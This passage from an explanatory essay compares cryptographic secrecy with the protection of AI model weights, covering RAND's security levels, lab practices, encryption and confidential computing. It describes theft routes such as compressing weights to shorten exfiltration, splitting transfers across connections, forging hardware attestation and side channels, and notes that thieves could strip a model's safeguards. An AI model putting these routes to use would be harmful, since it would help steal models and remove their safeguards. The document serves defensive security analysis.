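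The NSA still uses classified ciphers for some of its most sensitive communications. It can make up for the lack of outside review with its own large staff of codebreakers, and it controls who handles the equipment. But since 2003, the US government has also allowed its agencies to protect top secret information with AES, whose design is public.

Agencies have also kept design methods secret, with mixed results. In the early 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. The government published the full cipher, but nobody explained how the designers had chosen the tables at its core. Because the NSA had helped review the cipher, critics suspected a backdoor.

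In 1990 Biham and Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack ciphers by encrypting pairs of messages that differ slightly and tracking how the differences spread. It broke many ciphers, but DES resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the designers of DES, explained that IBM's team had known of the technique by 1974 and had chosen the cipher's tables to withstand it. The team kept quiet at the NSA's request because the technique worked against so many other ciphers, and it stayed secret for about 16 years. The NSA had strengthened DES against this attack, but it had also favoured a short key of 56 bits, which eventually made the cipher insecure. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

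GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, kept an even greater discovery secret. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key in secret. James Ellis of GCHQ argued in 1970 that this was unnecessary. In 1973 Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method, in which the recipient publishes one key for encrypting messages and keeps a different one for decrypting them. GCHQ did not disclose this work publicly until December 1997.

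By then the method was in every web browser. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had published the general idea in 1976, and Rivest, Shamir and Leonard Adleman had found essentially Cocks's method in 1977. GCHQ's staff kept the secret for 24 years with no known leak, but outsiders made the same discovery after four. Outsiders took about four times as long to find the IBM team's technique, and nobody could have predicted the difference in 1974.

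### An open competition

When DES needed a successor, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers anywhere to submit designs, which had to be published in full. Fifteen designs entered the first round in 1998, and the entrants and other researchers tried to break them. When Deutsche Telekom's entry, MAGENTA, was presented at a conference, members of the audience found an attack on the spot. NIST chose five finalists in 1999. In October 2000 it picked Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001.

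Several of the losing designs had serious flaws, so openness did not make designers less prone to mistakes, but it exposed the mistakes before anyone's messages depended on the ciphers. TEA1 was already in use when its flaws became public in 2023.

Researchers still attack AES, now with the help of AI. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a better attack on AES with a 128-bit key, shortened from ten rounds to seven. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model found the attack, which would still need an impractical amount of data, according to The Hacker News (2026). The same project significantly weakened HAWK, a method for signing digital documents and one of nine candidates left in another open NIST process. As with MAGENTA, the attack came before NIST had chosen a standard.

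*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) repeats Schneier's caveat that open software is safer only if its developers promptly fix the flaws people find.

### The unexplained seeds

A fully published design can still attract suspicion if one choice goes unexplained. This happened to a set of elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000. Elliptic curves are equations whose solutions have a kind of arithmetic that computers use to agree on keys and prove their identity. NIST's curves now secure much of the web.

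Some curves are weak, so users want to know that nobody picked theirs for a hidden flaw. NIST's procedure was supposed to reassure them. It put a number called a seed through a scrambling function that is hard to reverse, then derived the curve from the result. Anyone could repeat the calculation, but the NSA had supplied the seeds "with no explanation or justification", according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). If the agency had known of a rare weakness that nobody else had discovered, it could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve.

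There was good reason to worry, because the NSA had put a backdoor in another NIST standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, as Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*. That design was public too. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen its constants might be able to predict its output, but they had no way to tell whether anyone could. In September 2013, news reports revealed that the NSA was spending $250 million a year on a programme that included inserting vulnerabilities into commercial systems. Bernstein and Lange (2016), in *Failures in NIST's ECC standards*, say the reports led people to question the curves as well.

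According to the usual story, an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, made the seeds in 1997 from a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and then forgot the exact words. Solinas died in 2023, and that year the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 to anyone who could find the source of the seeds.

A team at Anthropic claimed the bounty in October 2026, after its Claude model solved the puzzle. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, explains that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator, not from a sentence. The NSA had started the generator from the computer's clock and tried its output, 20 bytes at a time, until a seed produced a suitable curve. The seed of P-256, one of the two most widely used curves, was the 1,842nd the generator produced after someone started it at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. Valsorda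 wrote a separate program that reproduced the published seeds.

This almost rules out deliberate sabotage, because it limits how many curves the NSA could have chosen from. There were about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998. If the agency could have picked any of them as its starting time and then any of the first 16 suitable curves, it had about a billion options, or 2^30. It could expect to find a weak curve among them only if at least one curve in a billion was weak. The most detailed theory of how the NSA might have rigged the seeds, which Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described in 2017, needed about 2^70 options, a trillion times as many.

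The NSA published about half of the suitable seeds the generator produced, and Valsorda found no good explanation for why it skipped the rest. The figure of 16 curves per starting time is more than large enough to account for the skipped seeds.

Specialists had mostly trusted the curves anyway. In 2015 the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued that the NSA was unlikely to have known of a weakness that everyone else had missed for so long. But Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, writes that the doubt reduced trust, and Valsorda thinks the speculation damaged confidence in sound systems. Apparently the NSA had just not kept a record and wasn't guarding a secret.

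The curves had always satisfied Kerckhoffs's principle, but the principle doesn't protect users from a designer who knows something they don't. To protect against that, designers have to show that they couldn't have rigged the design. They can do this, for example, by taking their constants from the digits of pi.

### How far to trust the record

RC4, A5/1 and the others are a biased sample, as Grimes's three scandals were, because outsiders can study a secret cipher only after it becomes public. If a government has used an excellent classified cipher for forty years without a leak, no paper describes it. Researchers also have more reason to publish a flaw than to report that a design is sound.

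Some apparent successes may be failures that the owners never noticed. In 1940 US Army codebreakers reconstructed Purple, the machine that enciphered Japan's diplomatic messages, from intercepted traffic, without ever having seen one. Japanese diplomats kept using it until 1945. ETSI might still believe that TEA1 was secret if the Bochum researchers had been the only outsiders who had it.

Secrecy and weakness may also have the same cause. Governments that wanted to read foreign traffic had reason to ask for weak, secret ciphers. In TETRA's case, government members sat on the expert group that designed the original ciphers, and governments later recommended that the new ones stay secret. Export controls also limited key lengths in public products in the 1990s. Crypto-1 had to fit on a very cheap chip, and publishing its design would not have lengthened its key.

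The TETRA ciphers TEA1, TEA2 and TEA3 offer a rough test of whether secrecy itself makes a cipher weak, because they date from the same years, were equally secret and were made for the same family of radios. Outsiders broke TEA1 as soon as they examined it. Meijer and colleagues found no serious weakness in TEA2. Alich and colleagues found several strange choices in TEA3, including a substitution table in which one value appears twice and another is missing, but could not turn them into a practical attack. There are only three ciphers to compare, and outsiders have had only a few years to examine them, but the comparison suggests that secrecy doesn't make a cipher weak. In TEA1's case, secrecy let a deliberate weakness last for decades and hid it from the people who relied on the cipher.

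Many public ciphers have also weakened with age, as Murgatroyd argued in ETSI's defence. DES is an example, but its users knew from the start that the key had 56 bits, and critics were already warning in the 1970s that this was too short, so users could plan to replace it.

The bias in the sample matters less for explaining how the designs became public. RC4 was sold in software toolkits, A5/1 in phones and Crypto-1 in travel cards, so an attacker could buy a copy and study it for as long as necessary. A classified cipher in guarded military equipment is harder to obtain, which may be why Skipjack stayed secret until the NSA chose to release it.

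## Are model weights like a key?

Model weights are like a key in that they can stay secret while people use the model, so a developer can keep the file on guarded systems that few staff can enter. If someone steals the weights, however, the developer has no equivalent of changing the key, because the stolen copy still works even if the developer trains a new model.

### RAND's case for guarding weights

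Much of the current thinking about weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND on what it would take to stop thieves ranging from amateurs to governments. The report focuses on weights for two reasons.

Model weights are valuable because they are the product of the chips, data and technical knowledge that developers combine to train a model. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival would need all of those inputs to rebuild either model, but a thief who has the weights needs only chips to run them and the model's architecture, or how its parts fit together. Generating 750 words cost an estimated half a cent or less in 2024, and the thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

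The other reason was that weights looked easier to protect than the alternatives. Many researchers and engineers need to know a model's architecture to do their jobs, and they can memorise it. Developers often get training data from public websites or commercial sellers, where others can get it too. But most people who work with a model don't need to read its weights. They can send it questions through an interface that offers no way to copy the weights.

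RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and compiled 38 ways to steal weights. It included a route if attackers had used it in the real world, or if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge. For a few advanced routes it relied on experts who said that attackers had used them, although no public evidence existed. It then described five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker:

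| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading cyber powers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those powers |

RAND advised developers to keep all copies of model weights on a small number of monitored systems and to authorise fewer people to access the weights. Kerckhoffs had objected to the code dictionary for the same reason, that a secret is harder to keep when many people have access to it.

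The early leaks support this advice. RAND counted one permanent leak of a model that was then at the frontier, and possibly a second. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed copy of a model. Both developers had already given copies to outsiders, so nobody had to break into their systems.

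### Weights beside a key and a method

The five properties of a guardable secret give weights a mixed score:

| Property | Random 128-bit key | Model weights | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few holders | Yes: two machines are enough | Partly: few people need access, but many machines hold copies | No: the people who apply it have to know it |
| Replaceable | Yes: the old key stops working | No: a stolen copy works indefinitely | No: a rival who learns it can keep using it |
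| Usable without being seen | Yes: it stays inside the device | Mostly: users and most staff need only the answers | Rarely: people have to understand it to apply it |
| Impossible to guess or rediscover | Yes | Partly: nobody can guess the numbers, but a rival can train an equally good model | No: other researchers work on the same problems |
| Not revealed by behaviour | Yes, if the cipher is good | Partly: answers don't normally show the weights, but rivals can train on them | Partly: a model's behaviour can give hints |

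In a later study, RAND also ranked methods, which it calls algorithmic insights, below weights, because knowledge of them is distributed across an organisation.

Model weights have few holders only if we count people and leave out machines. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) takes up a trillion bytes if each parameter needs one byte. The operator has to split that file among at least six chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, so an operator that devotes 60,000 such chips to one model can run up to 10,000 copies at once. Every copy is worth stealing, because the chips normally hold the weights unencrypted while they calculate.

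*CloakLM* (2026), a paper about protecting weights in chip memory, points out that training usually takes place on purpose-built clusters that their owners control closely. Developers then serve the finished model from rented chips and shared data centres in many places, and leave the same weights there through millions of requests. Most of these copies run the same software under the same administrators, so their risks aren't independent. But each new site or cloud company brings its own staff, equipment and mistakes.

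Weights are least like a key when it comes to replacement, because a thief can keep using stolen weights after the developer replaces them. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key, a password that lets a program send requests to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, which was exposed for about two weeks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company learned of this from an outside tip, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. The contractors took no weights. If they had, Anthropic could still have closed the route just as quickly, but the contractors would have kept the model.

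Many of a model's safeguards are part of its weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could also remove these safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version of the model at scale.

### Why a large secret can be easier to guard

Size affects different ways of losing a secret, so either a small or a large size can make a secret easier to guard. A key is easy to guard partly because it is tiny, while weights are easier to guard because they are huge. A training method is hard to guard even though it is also tiny.

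A 128-bit key fits inside a small hardened device that never reveals it, but a thief who did get the key could write it on a scrap of paper. A method can be just as short, but people have to understand it to use it, so they still know it when they leave work. Model weights are far too large to memorize. Copying out a trillion parameters by hand, at one per second, would take about 32,000 years.

A thief therefore has to move the weights over a network or on a storage device. One trillion parameters at one byte each come to eight trillion bits, which take this long to send:

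| Speed of connection | Time to send the weights |
|---|---|
| 100 kilobits a second | About 2.5 years |
| 10 megabits a second | About 9 days |
| 10 gigabits a second | About 13 minutes |

Transferring the key would take 13 microseconds at 10 megabits a second. The size of the weights protects them only if the owner restricts the connection and notices unusual traffic before the transfer is complete. If a guard stops a 10-megabit transfer after one day, the thief has about 11% of the file, which isn't enough to run the model, but a 10-gigabit transfer would have finished long before then.

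Developers can restrict outgoing data this severely because text takes up little data. An English word and the space after it take up about six bytes, so 10 megabits a second is enough for roughly 200,000 words a second. A service that sends a thousand times as many words needs 10 gigabits a second in total, but it can divide this among a thousand separately limited connections. A thief who controls one connection still needs nine days to copy the file, but one who controls all of them can take a different part through each and finish in 13 minutes.

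A thief can also shrink the file. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) found that compression designed for theft can significantly shorten the transfer. Compressing the weights to a tenth of their size would cut a nine-day transfer to about 22 hours, with some loss of quality. Network limits also don't stop someone who can copy the files inside the data centre and carry them out, because a terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

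### What the laboratories do in 2026

Anthropic has described its weight security in more detail than most developers have. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes new limits on how much data can leave the systems that store the weights. The limits were preliminary, and the company expected to lower them until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to get the weights out unnoticed. Employees who need access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their permission expires automatically.

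The company designed these protections to stop criminals, corporate spies, terrorists and most insiders. They were not meant to stop a government that targets Anthropic specifically, or a "sophisticated" insider, which Anthropic defines as anyone who has or can request access to systems that process weights. The standard therefore did not cover the people who hold the secret, although the two-person rule makes it harder for any of them to act alone.

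The exclusions remained in 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on Anthropic's 186-page document, lists ten controls on weights, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval and hourly identity checks for the most powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten and removed those caveats from the public version. The company also stated that no frontier developer, itself included, could reliably stop the most capable states.

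*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on AI companies' internal models, also puts frontier developers at about SL3. A former member of Anthropic's security team reached a similar conclusion in a talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, and partly blamed the companies' incentives. These are outsiders' estimates, and no independent body publishes a security level for each company.

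Companies have promised more than this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that 11 of the safety policies it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* included weight security. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reported that the next security standard in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy was meant to protect weights against states, but doubted that the company was on track. It also noted that Google DeepMind's plans went no higher than SL4.

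Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now recommends security of roughly SL4 for the whole industry once models can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic says it can't commit to this alone, because if one developer stopped to improve its protections while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. This is a reasonable account of the competition, but it means the weights may not have SL4 protection when the company thinks they need it.

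Anthropic is still working towards stronger protection. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks, which have no ordinary connection to the internet, would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much such networks would slow its staff, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. It had done less work on the physical security that isolation would also require. It has since added goals for the physical security of its data centres, as part of a wider programme due by July 2027.

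Anthropic's *Previous goals* also includes a possible trial in which even the company's own researchers would work with models only through interfaces, without direct access to the raw weights. This would make weights as much like a key as they can be, since almost nobody would need to see them. The trial was one of several candidate projects, and the company started with two others.

None of the leading developers appears to publish how many people can access its weights, so outsiders can't apply the calculation for holders. Nobody has publicly documented a theft of weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, but as with secret ciphers, the lack of known thefts is only weak evidence of security. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. This was the kind of knowledge staff discuss in messages, which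 don't contain terabytes of weights.

### Brundage's comparison with private keys

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025) that security is worth pursuing even if no developer can stop the most capable states. He concedes much of the case against it, including that attackers have to succeed only once and can spend heavily. Stuxnet, the computer attack that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, reportedly cost about a billion dollars. He also accepts that a company that slowed its research by half to improve security would lose to its competitors. Since a company can't protect everything, Brundage wants it to concentrate on weights, and he suspects that protecting most methods would cost too much.

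Brundage's main example of success is the private keys of root certificate authorities, the organisations whose digital signatures web browsers use to check which sites are genuine. A thief could make billions of dollars with these keys, yet their owners routinely keep them safe while people all over the world depend on them. Hardly anyone needs to handle such a key directly, and Brundage argues that the same is true of weights. Customers can already query models, and sometimes train them further, without receiving a copy of the weights.

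In a data centre that applied this idea, several people would have to approve any transfer of weights. Equipment at both ends of every cable would let through only certain kinds of data, up to a daily limit, and anything else would trigger a review. Nobody would be allowed near the chips unless several other people were watching.

The comparison is sound for holders and direct access, but weights differ from root keys in two important ways. A certificate authority typically keeps its root key offline in a vault and uses it only occasionally, while a popular model's weights have to sit in working chips day and night. Browser makers can also stop trusting a root key, but no one can do the same to stolen weights. Browser makers did this in 2011, after intruders used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, to issue fraudulent certificates. DigiNotar went bankrupt within weeks, but the certificates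 stopped working in updated browsers. Root keys show that an industry will accept expensive routines to guard a valuable secret, but they don't show that those routines will work for a secret that thousands of machines are using.

Brundage asks only that stealing a model should cost much more than recreating it, not that security be perfect. This is a sensible target, but it rises as training gets more expensive. Spending $1 billion to steal a model that cost $100 million to train makes no financial sense. If training costs $2 billion, the same operation saves the thief half the money. It may also save time, which a government could value more. *AI Security Priorities* estimates that a successful theft could wipe out years of technological advantage.

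### Muffett's comparison with Unix

The security engineer Alec Muffett, in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, thinks the effort to secure model weights will fail. Muffett accepts that RAND's recommendations are good security practice and would apply them to a company's personnel database, but has watched attempts to control three other kinds of information (the Unix operating system's source code, strong cryptography, and copied music and films) and considers Unix the closest parallel.

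AT&T owned Unix, which ran on university computers. Researchers needed the source code, the program's readable text, so AT&T and other suppliers provided it under strict legal conditions that people largely ignored. Enthusiasts passed copies around from about 1975. Around 1995, Linux, a free system with published source code, became a credible replacement, and most commercial versions of Unix eventually died out. Muffett concludes that a company keeps its lead by sharing its work widely and improving it faster than anyone else, and that those who rely on laws and secrecy will lose. As evidence that AI is going the same way, Muffett notes that hobbyists were running a 671-billion-parameter model on $1,500 computers less than two years after the first major leak of a company's model.

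One of the two failures in this history was the copying of Unix, whose code had too many holders to stay secret. AT&T had to give the code to universities because researchers needed to read and change it. A company that sells answers from a model doesn't have to give its customers the weights, so this part of the parallel is weak. It fits LLaMA much better, since Meta did send out copies of the weights.

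But Linux displaced Unix, and its programmers wrote their own code, so better security at AT&T would not have stopped them. Muffett has a stronger case here, on the fourth property in the table. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained the 671-billion-parameter model and released the weights, so that model was not stolen either. However, programmers could write an operating system on ordinary computers, while training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, so fewer groups can repeat what the Linux programmers did.

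The value of guarding weights then depends on how good the free alternatives are. RAND agrees that once a developer has published a model, there is no value in securing particular copies of it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* rates GLM 5.3, an openly available model, as being as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation only. If so, a thief would gain little from Mythos 5. But the best open models generally trail the best closed ones by some months, and guarding weights can keep theft from closing that gap, though it can't stop rivals from closing it by developing better models themselves.

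Muffett is also mainly concerned with who wins the market, whereas RAND wanted to prevent misuse too. Openness might be the best commercial strategy and still give a dangerous model to people who should not have it.

### How long do stolen weights stay valuable?

Newer models reduce the harm from a theft. Brundage thought in 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main area of competition. If that is typical, a stolen model loses much of its commercial value within a year, and its owner doesn't have to keep it secret for a decade. If 50 people have access and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in any year, the weights have about a 95% chance of staying secret for one year and about a 61% chance of staying secret for ten. A thief who can take out only 100 kilobits a second would need two and a half years to copy the whole file, and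 by then the model might be badly out of date.

Replacing a model is still not the same as replacing a key, because the old model remains as capable as it was. A thief who acts quickly also has the model during the months when it is most valuable. In that time, a rival developer could use the stolen model to speed up its own research, or train it further, and keep those gains after the original is obsolete.

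Whether a stolen model becomes less dangerous as it ages depends on the kind of misuse. Software companies can use newer models to find and fix flaws that an older one could exploit, so a stolen model may become less useful for hacking, at least against those who install the fixes. Human bodies can't be fixed in this way. If a model can help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, it can still do so after its developer has released better models.

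## Can the weights be protected by a smaller secret?

Encryption lets a developer keep model weights on ordinary storage and guard only a key of a few hundred bits. But the chips that run the model have to decrypt the weights first, so the protection also depends on how secure those chips are and on who can give them the key.

### From a terabyte to 256 bits

Suppose a developer has a model with a trillion parameters, in a file of eight trillion bits. Layered encryption works like this:

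1. A computer generates a random 256-bit data key and encrypts the weights with it, using a public cipher such as AES.
2. A hardened device generates another random key, the master key, and uses it to encrypt the data key.
3. The developer stores the encrypted data key beside the encrypted weights and deletes the unencrypted copies of both.
4. To load the model, an approved machine sends the encrypted data key to the device, which decrypts it and sends it back. The master key never leaves the device.

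The developer now has to guard a secret about 31 billion times smaller than the file. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, allows the encrypted weights to sit in cloud storage with weaker protection than the machines that decrypt them. RAND's recommended controls also include hardware-based encryption of stored weights.

The second layer makes keys easier to replace. A developer who changes the master key has to re-encrypt only the 256-bit data key. Changing the data key means re-encrypting the whole file, but even that is quick. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that one processor core could encrypt about 13.9 gigabytes a second in tests, so a terabyte would take about 72 seconds.

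A thief who copied the encrypted file before the change can still wait for the old data key to leak or for someone to break the cipher.

The hardened device protects the master key by having no command that reads it out. It accepts only a few requests, such as one to decrypt a data key. A speaker at the AI Engineer conference explained that a machine's identity key needs similar hardware because anyone who copied the key to another machine could impersonate the first one (AI Engineer, 2025).

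A thief doesn't need the master key, though, if the device accepts the thief's requests. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that decrypting the model now depends on having authorisation instead of "knowing the key". The developer therefore has to decide which requests the device should accept.

### Why the model has to be decrypted

To answer a question, a chip multiplies the model's weights by numbers that represent the user's text, which requires the unencrypted weights. Most AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) note in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that code and data must be unencrypted in a GPU's memory while the GPU works on them. Encrypted storage therefore protects the weights from a thief who takes a disk, but not from one who controls a machine that is running the model.

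Homomorphic encryption would avoid this by calculating on data that stays encrypted. For example, the owner of two hidden numbers, 5 and 7, can have a stranger add them without revealing them. The owner adds 40 to the first and 60 to the second, and gives the stranger 45 and 67. The stranger returns their sum, 112, and the owner subtracts 100 to get 12. Multiplication is harder. The stranger would return 3,015, and the owner can't recover 35 by subtracting a fixed amount, because the amount depends on the hidden numbers.

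Language models need enormous numbers of additions and multiplications. Mathematicians have known since 2009 how to do both on encrypted data, but the methods have typically made calculations at least thousands of times slower on ordinary processors. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that the technique was not mature enough to run AI models at the necessary scale and speed. Even if it were, there would still be a key to protect, because the answers would come out encrypted and, in the standard schemes, the key that decrypts them also decrypts the weights.

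### A protected area and a signed report

Confidential computing is a less demanding compromise, in which the chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area. The processor encrypts this area's memory with a key that the operating system never receives, so an administrator who controls the rest of the machine, or the cloud company that owns it, should see only scrambled data. NVIDIA, which makes most of the GPUs used for AI, has extended the protected area to its GPUs and encrypts the data traveling between them and the main processor.

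The device that holds the master key also has to know that it is dealing with a real protected area running the right software. It finds out through attestation:

1. When the protected area starts, the hardware computes a short fingerprint of the software in it.
2. The area creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private.
3. The hardware puts the fingerprint and the temporary public key into a report and signs it.
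4. The master-key device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved software.
5. If they match, the device encrypts the data key with the temporary public key and sends it. Only the protected area can decrypt it and use it to unlock the weights.

If a thief adds a line to the software that copies the weights out, the fingerprint changes and the device does not send the key. The signature depends on a secret inside the hardware. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that the company fuses a signing key into each GPU during manufacture and that no software can read it. Attestation typically happens once, at startup, so it doesn't delay individual answers.

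This arrangement follows Kerckhoffs's principle closely. The program in the protected area is normally not secret, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn developers not to put any secrets in it, because anyone who takes it apart could find them. They want the model's owner, the cloud company and ideally the customers to be able to read the source code, so that each can build the program independently and check that it matches the version in use.

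### What is running in 2026, and how fast

Companies already sell AI services that use confidential computing, but mainly to hide customers' data from the operator. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* introduced such a service in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the service would also run on NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres, with its full protections phased in over the summer. The Canadian company Cohere added encrypted processing to its Model Vault service in September, according to Kerner's *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (2026). OpenAI began a pilot with a small group of business customers in November, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026).

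These services still have a small share of the market. Miller (2026) estimates in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that providers using protected hardware handle 0.5% or less of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many AI companies.

The same hardware can protect weights. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that if the weights are decrypted only inside the protected area, a thief has to break the same defences that guard users' questions. The clearest commercial case is Google's offer to run its Gemini models in customers' own data centres, which Google doesn't control. NVIDIA says its confidential computing protects sensitive code in the models from unauthorised access. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE published a more general but less advanced scheme, an open standard for locking weights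 to approved hardware. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026).

Protection now slows well-configured systems only slightly. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same machine with protection on and off, and NVIDIA made a similar comparison on a newer chip. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of the field, gives a figure for the slowdown on the older H100.

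| GPU | Task | Loss of speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Specific test workloads | 4–8% | *When Agents Handle Secrets* |
| B200 | Answering, well configured | 1–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 | Answering, standard software | 30–40% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 | Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 | Answering | 1–7.5% | NVIDIA |

The software makes such a difference because protection slows the GPU's communications but barely slows its calculations. Asad and Grunseid found that sending the GPU one instruction took about 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In a test that imitated a language model, each step needed about 181 instructions. Protection made the step take 2.4 times as long when the processor sent them one by one, but only 4% longer when it sent them as a single bundle. Protection slows training more because the GPUs constantly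 exchange data, which they have to encrypt.

Asad and Grunseid work for a company that sells confidential computing, and NVIDIA sells the chips, so both have an interest in reporting low numbers. But both publish their configurations, which others can test.

In 2025, Brundage wrote that by all accounts the available features could not handle weights as large as those companies use. That has partly changed, because NVIDIA's protection now covers up to eight GPUs together. Eight B200s have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory, enough to hold a trillion parameters at one byte each. Models that need several machines remain harder to protect, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure that case.

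### Attacks on the hardware

A thief doesn't have to break the encryption if they can forge the hardware's signed report. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed in *TEE.fail* that this was possible with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. They extracted a signing key from an Intel processor that Intel's checks rated as fully trusted. They could then pass NVIDIA's attestation while running AI software with no protection.

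A developer's master-key device might accept such a report and send the data key to an unprotected machine. If the device trusts all genuine processors of a certain type, every such processor in the world counts as a holder of the secret, because a thief can buy one, extract its signing key at home and use it to request the weights.

In *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues built a different device from $159 of parts. On an up-to-date Intel system, they used it to make a machine running their own software pass attestation as an approved one. An attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access to the hardware, once. The researchers suggest that the attacker could be a technician, someone who tampers with equipment in transit, or a government that compels access.

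Both attacks exploit compromises that chip makers made to protect more memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel's earlier design for personal computers covered 512 megabytes, while the server version covers up to a terabyte but uses weaker memory encryption. Intel told them it can't fix this in current processors with an update. The size of model weights makes them harder to carry out of a building, but here it is a disadvantage because they need a lot of protected memory.

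Intel (2025) replied that it does not claim that its technology stops physical attacks of this kind. This position is reasonable if a developer runs its models in its own data centre, where an attacker would also have to get past the guards. It is much less reassuring for weights on a customer's premises, because the customer controls the building and may be the attacker.

Some attacks don't need physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's protection that lets a malicious operator read protected memory or forge reports. *SKYFALL*, another attack on AMD processors, lets highly privileged software recover data from protected areas. It uses a side channel, the traces a computation leaves, such as its timing or its effect on shared parts of a chip. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights through a side channel.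 *When Agents Handle Secrets* warns that nobody has systematically studied which traces language models leave in protected hardware.

Attestation also shows which software is running but not where. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues found that an attacker could divert a connection from a genuine protected machine to a compromised one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). They tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. The problem affected Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages with AI.

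Developers can limit the damage by approving only individual processors they know are in secure buildings, as Chuang and colleagues recommend, so that a thief can't use a processor bought elsewhere. Apple keeps a permanent record of all the Google hardware in its service. For components that could leak users' data, it also requires evidence that relies on at least two independent vendors, so a stolen signing key from one vendor is not enough.

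### Trusting the chip maker

A manufacturer that controls the signing keys can vouch for a machine that isn't protected. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) raised this problem with Apple's original service. Apple effectively owned the keys that signed the reports, so it could give users only limited guarantees. An AI developer that rents NVIDIA and Intel hardware has to trust both companies and anyone who can hack or coerce them.

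Outsiders also have trouble checking the hardware. NVIDIA has published only part of its system's design, so Gu and colleagues, at IBM and Ohio State University, had to reconstruct how it works by intercepting messages between its components and comparing them with patents. There is no public evidence of a deliberate weakness, but buyers of TETRA radios had none either until researchers extracted the ciphers. A developer that relies on NVIDIA's protection has a similar problem.

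### How authorities handle root keys

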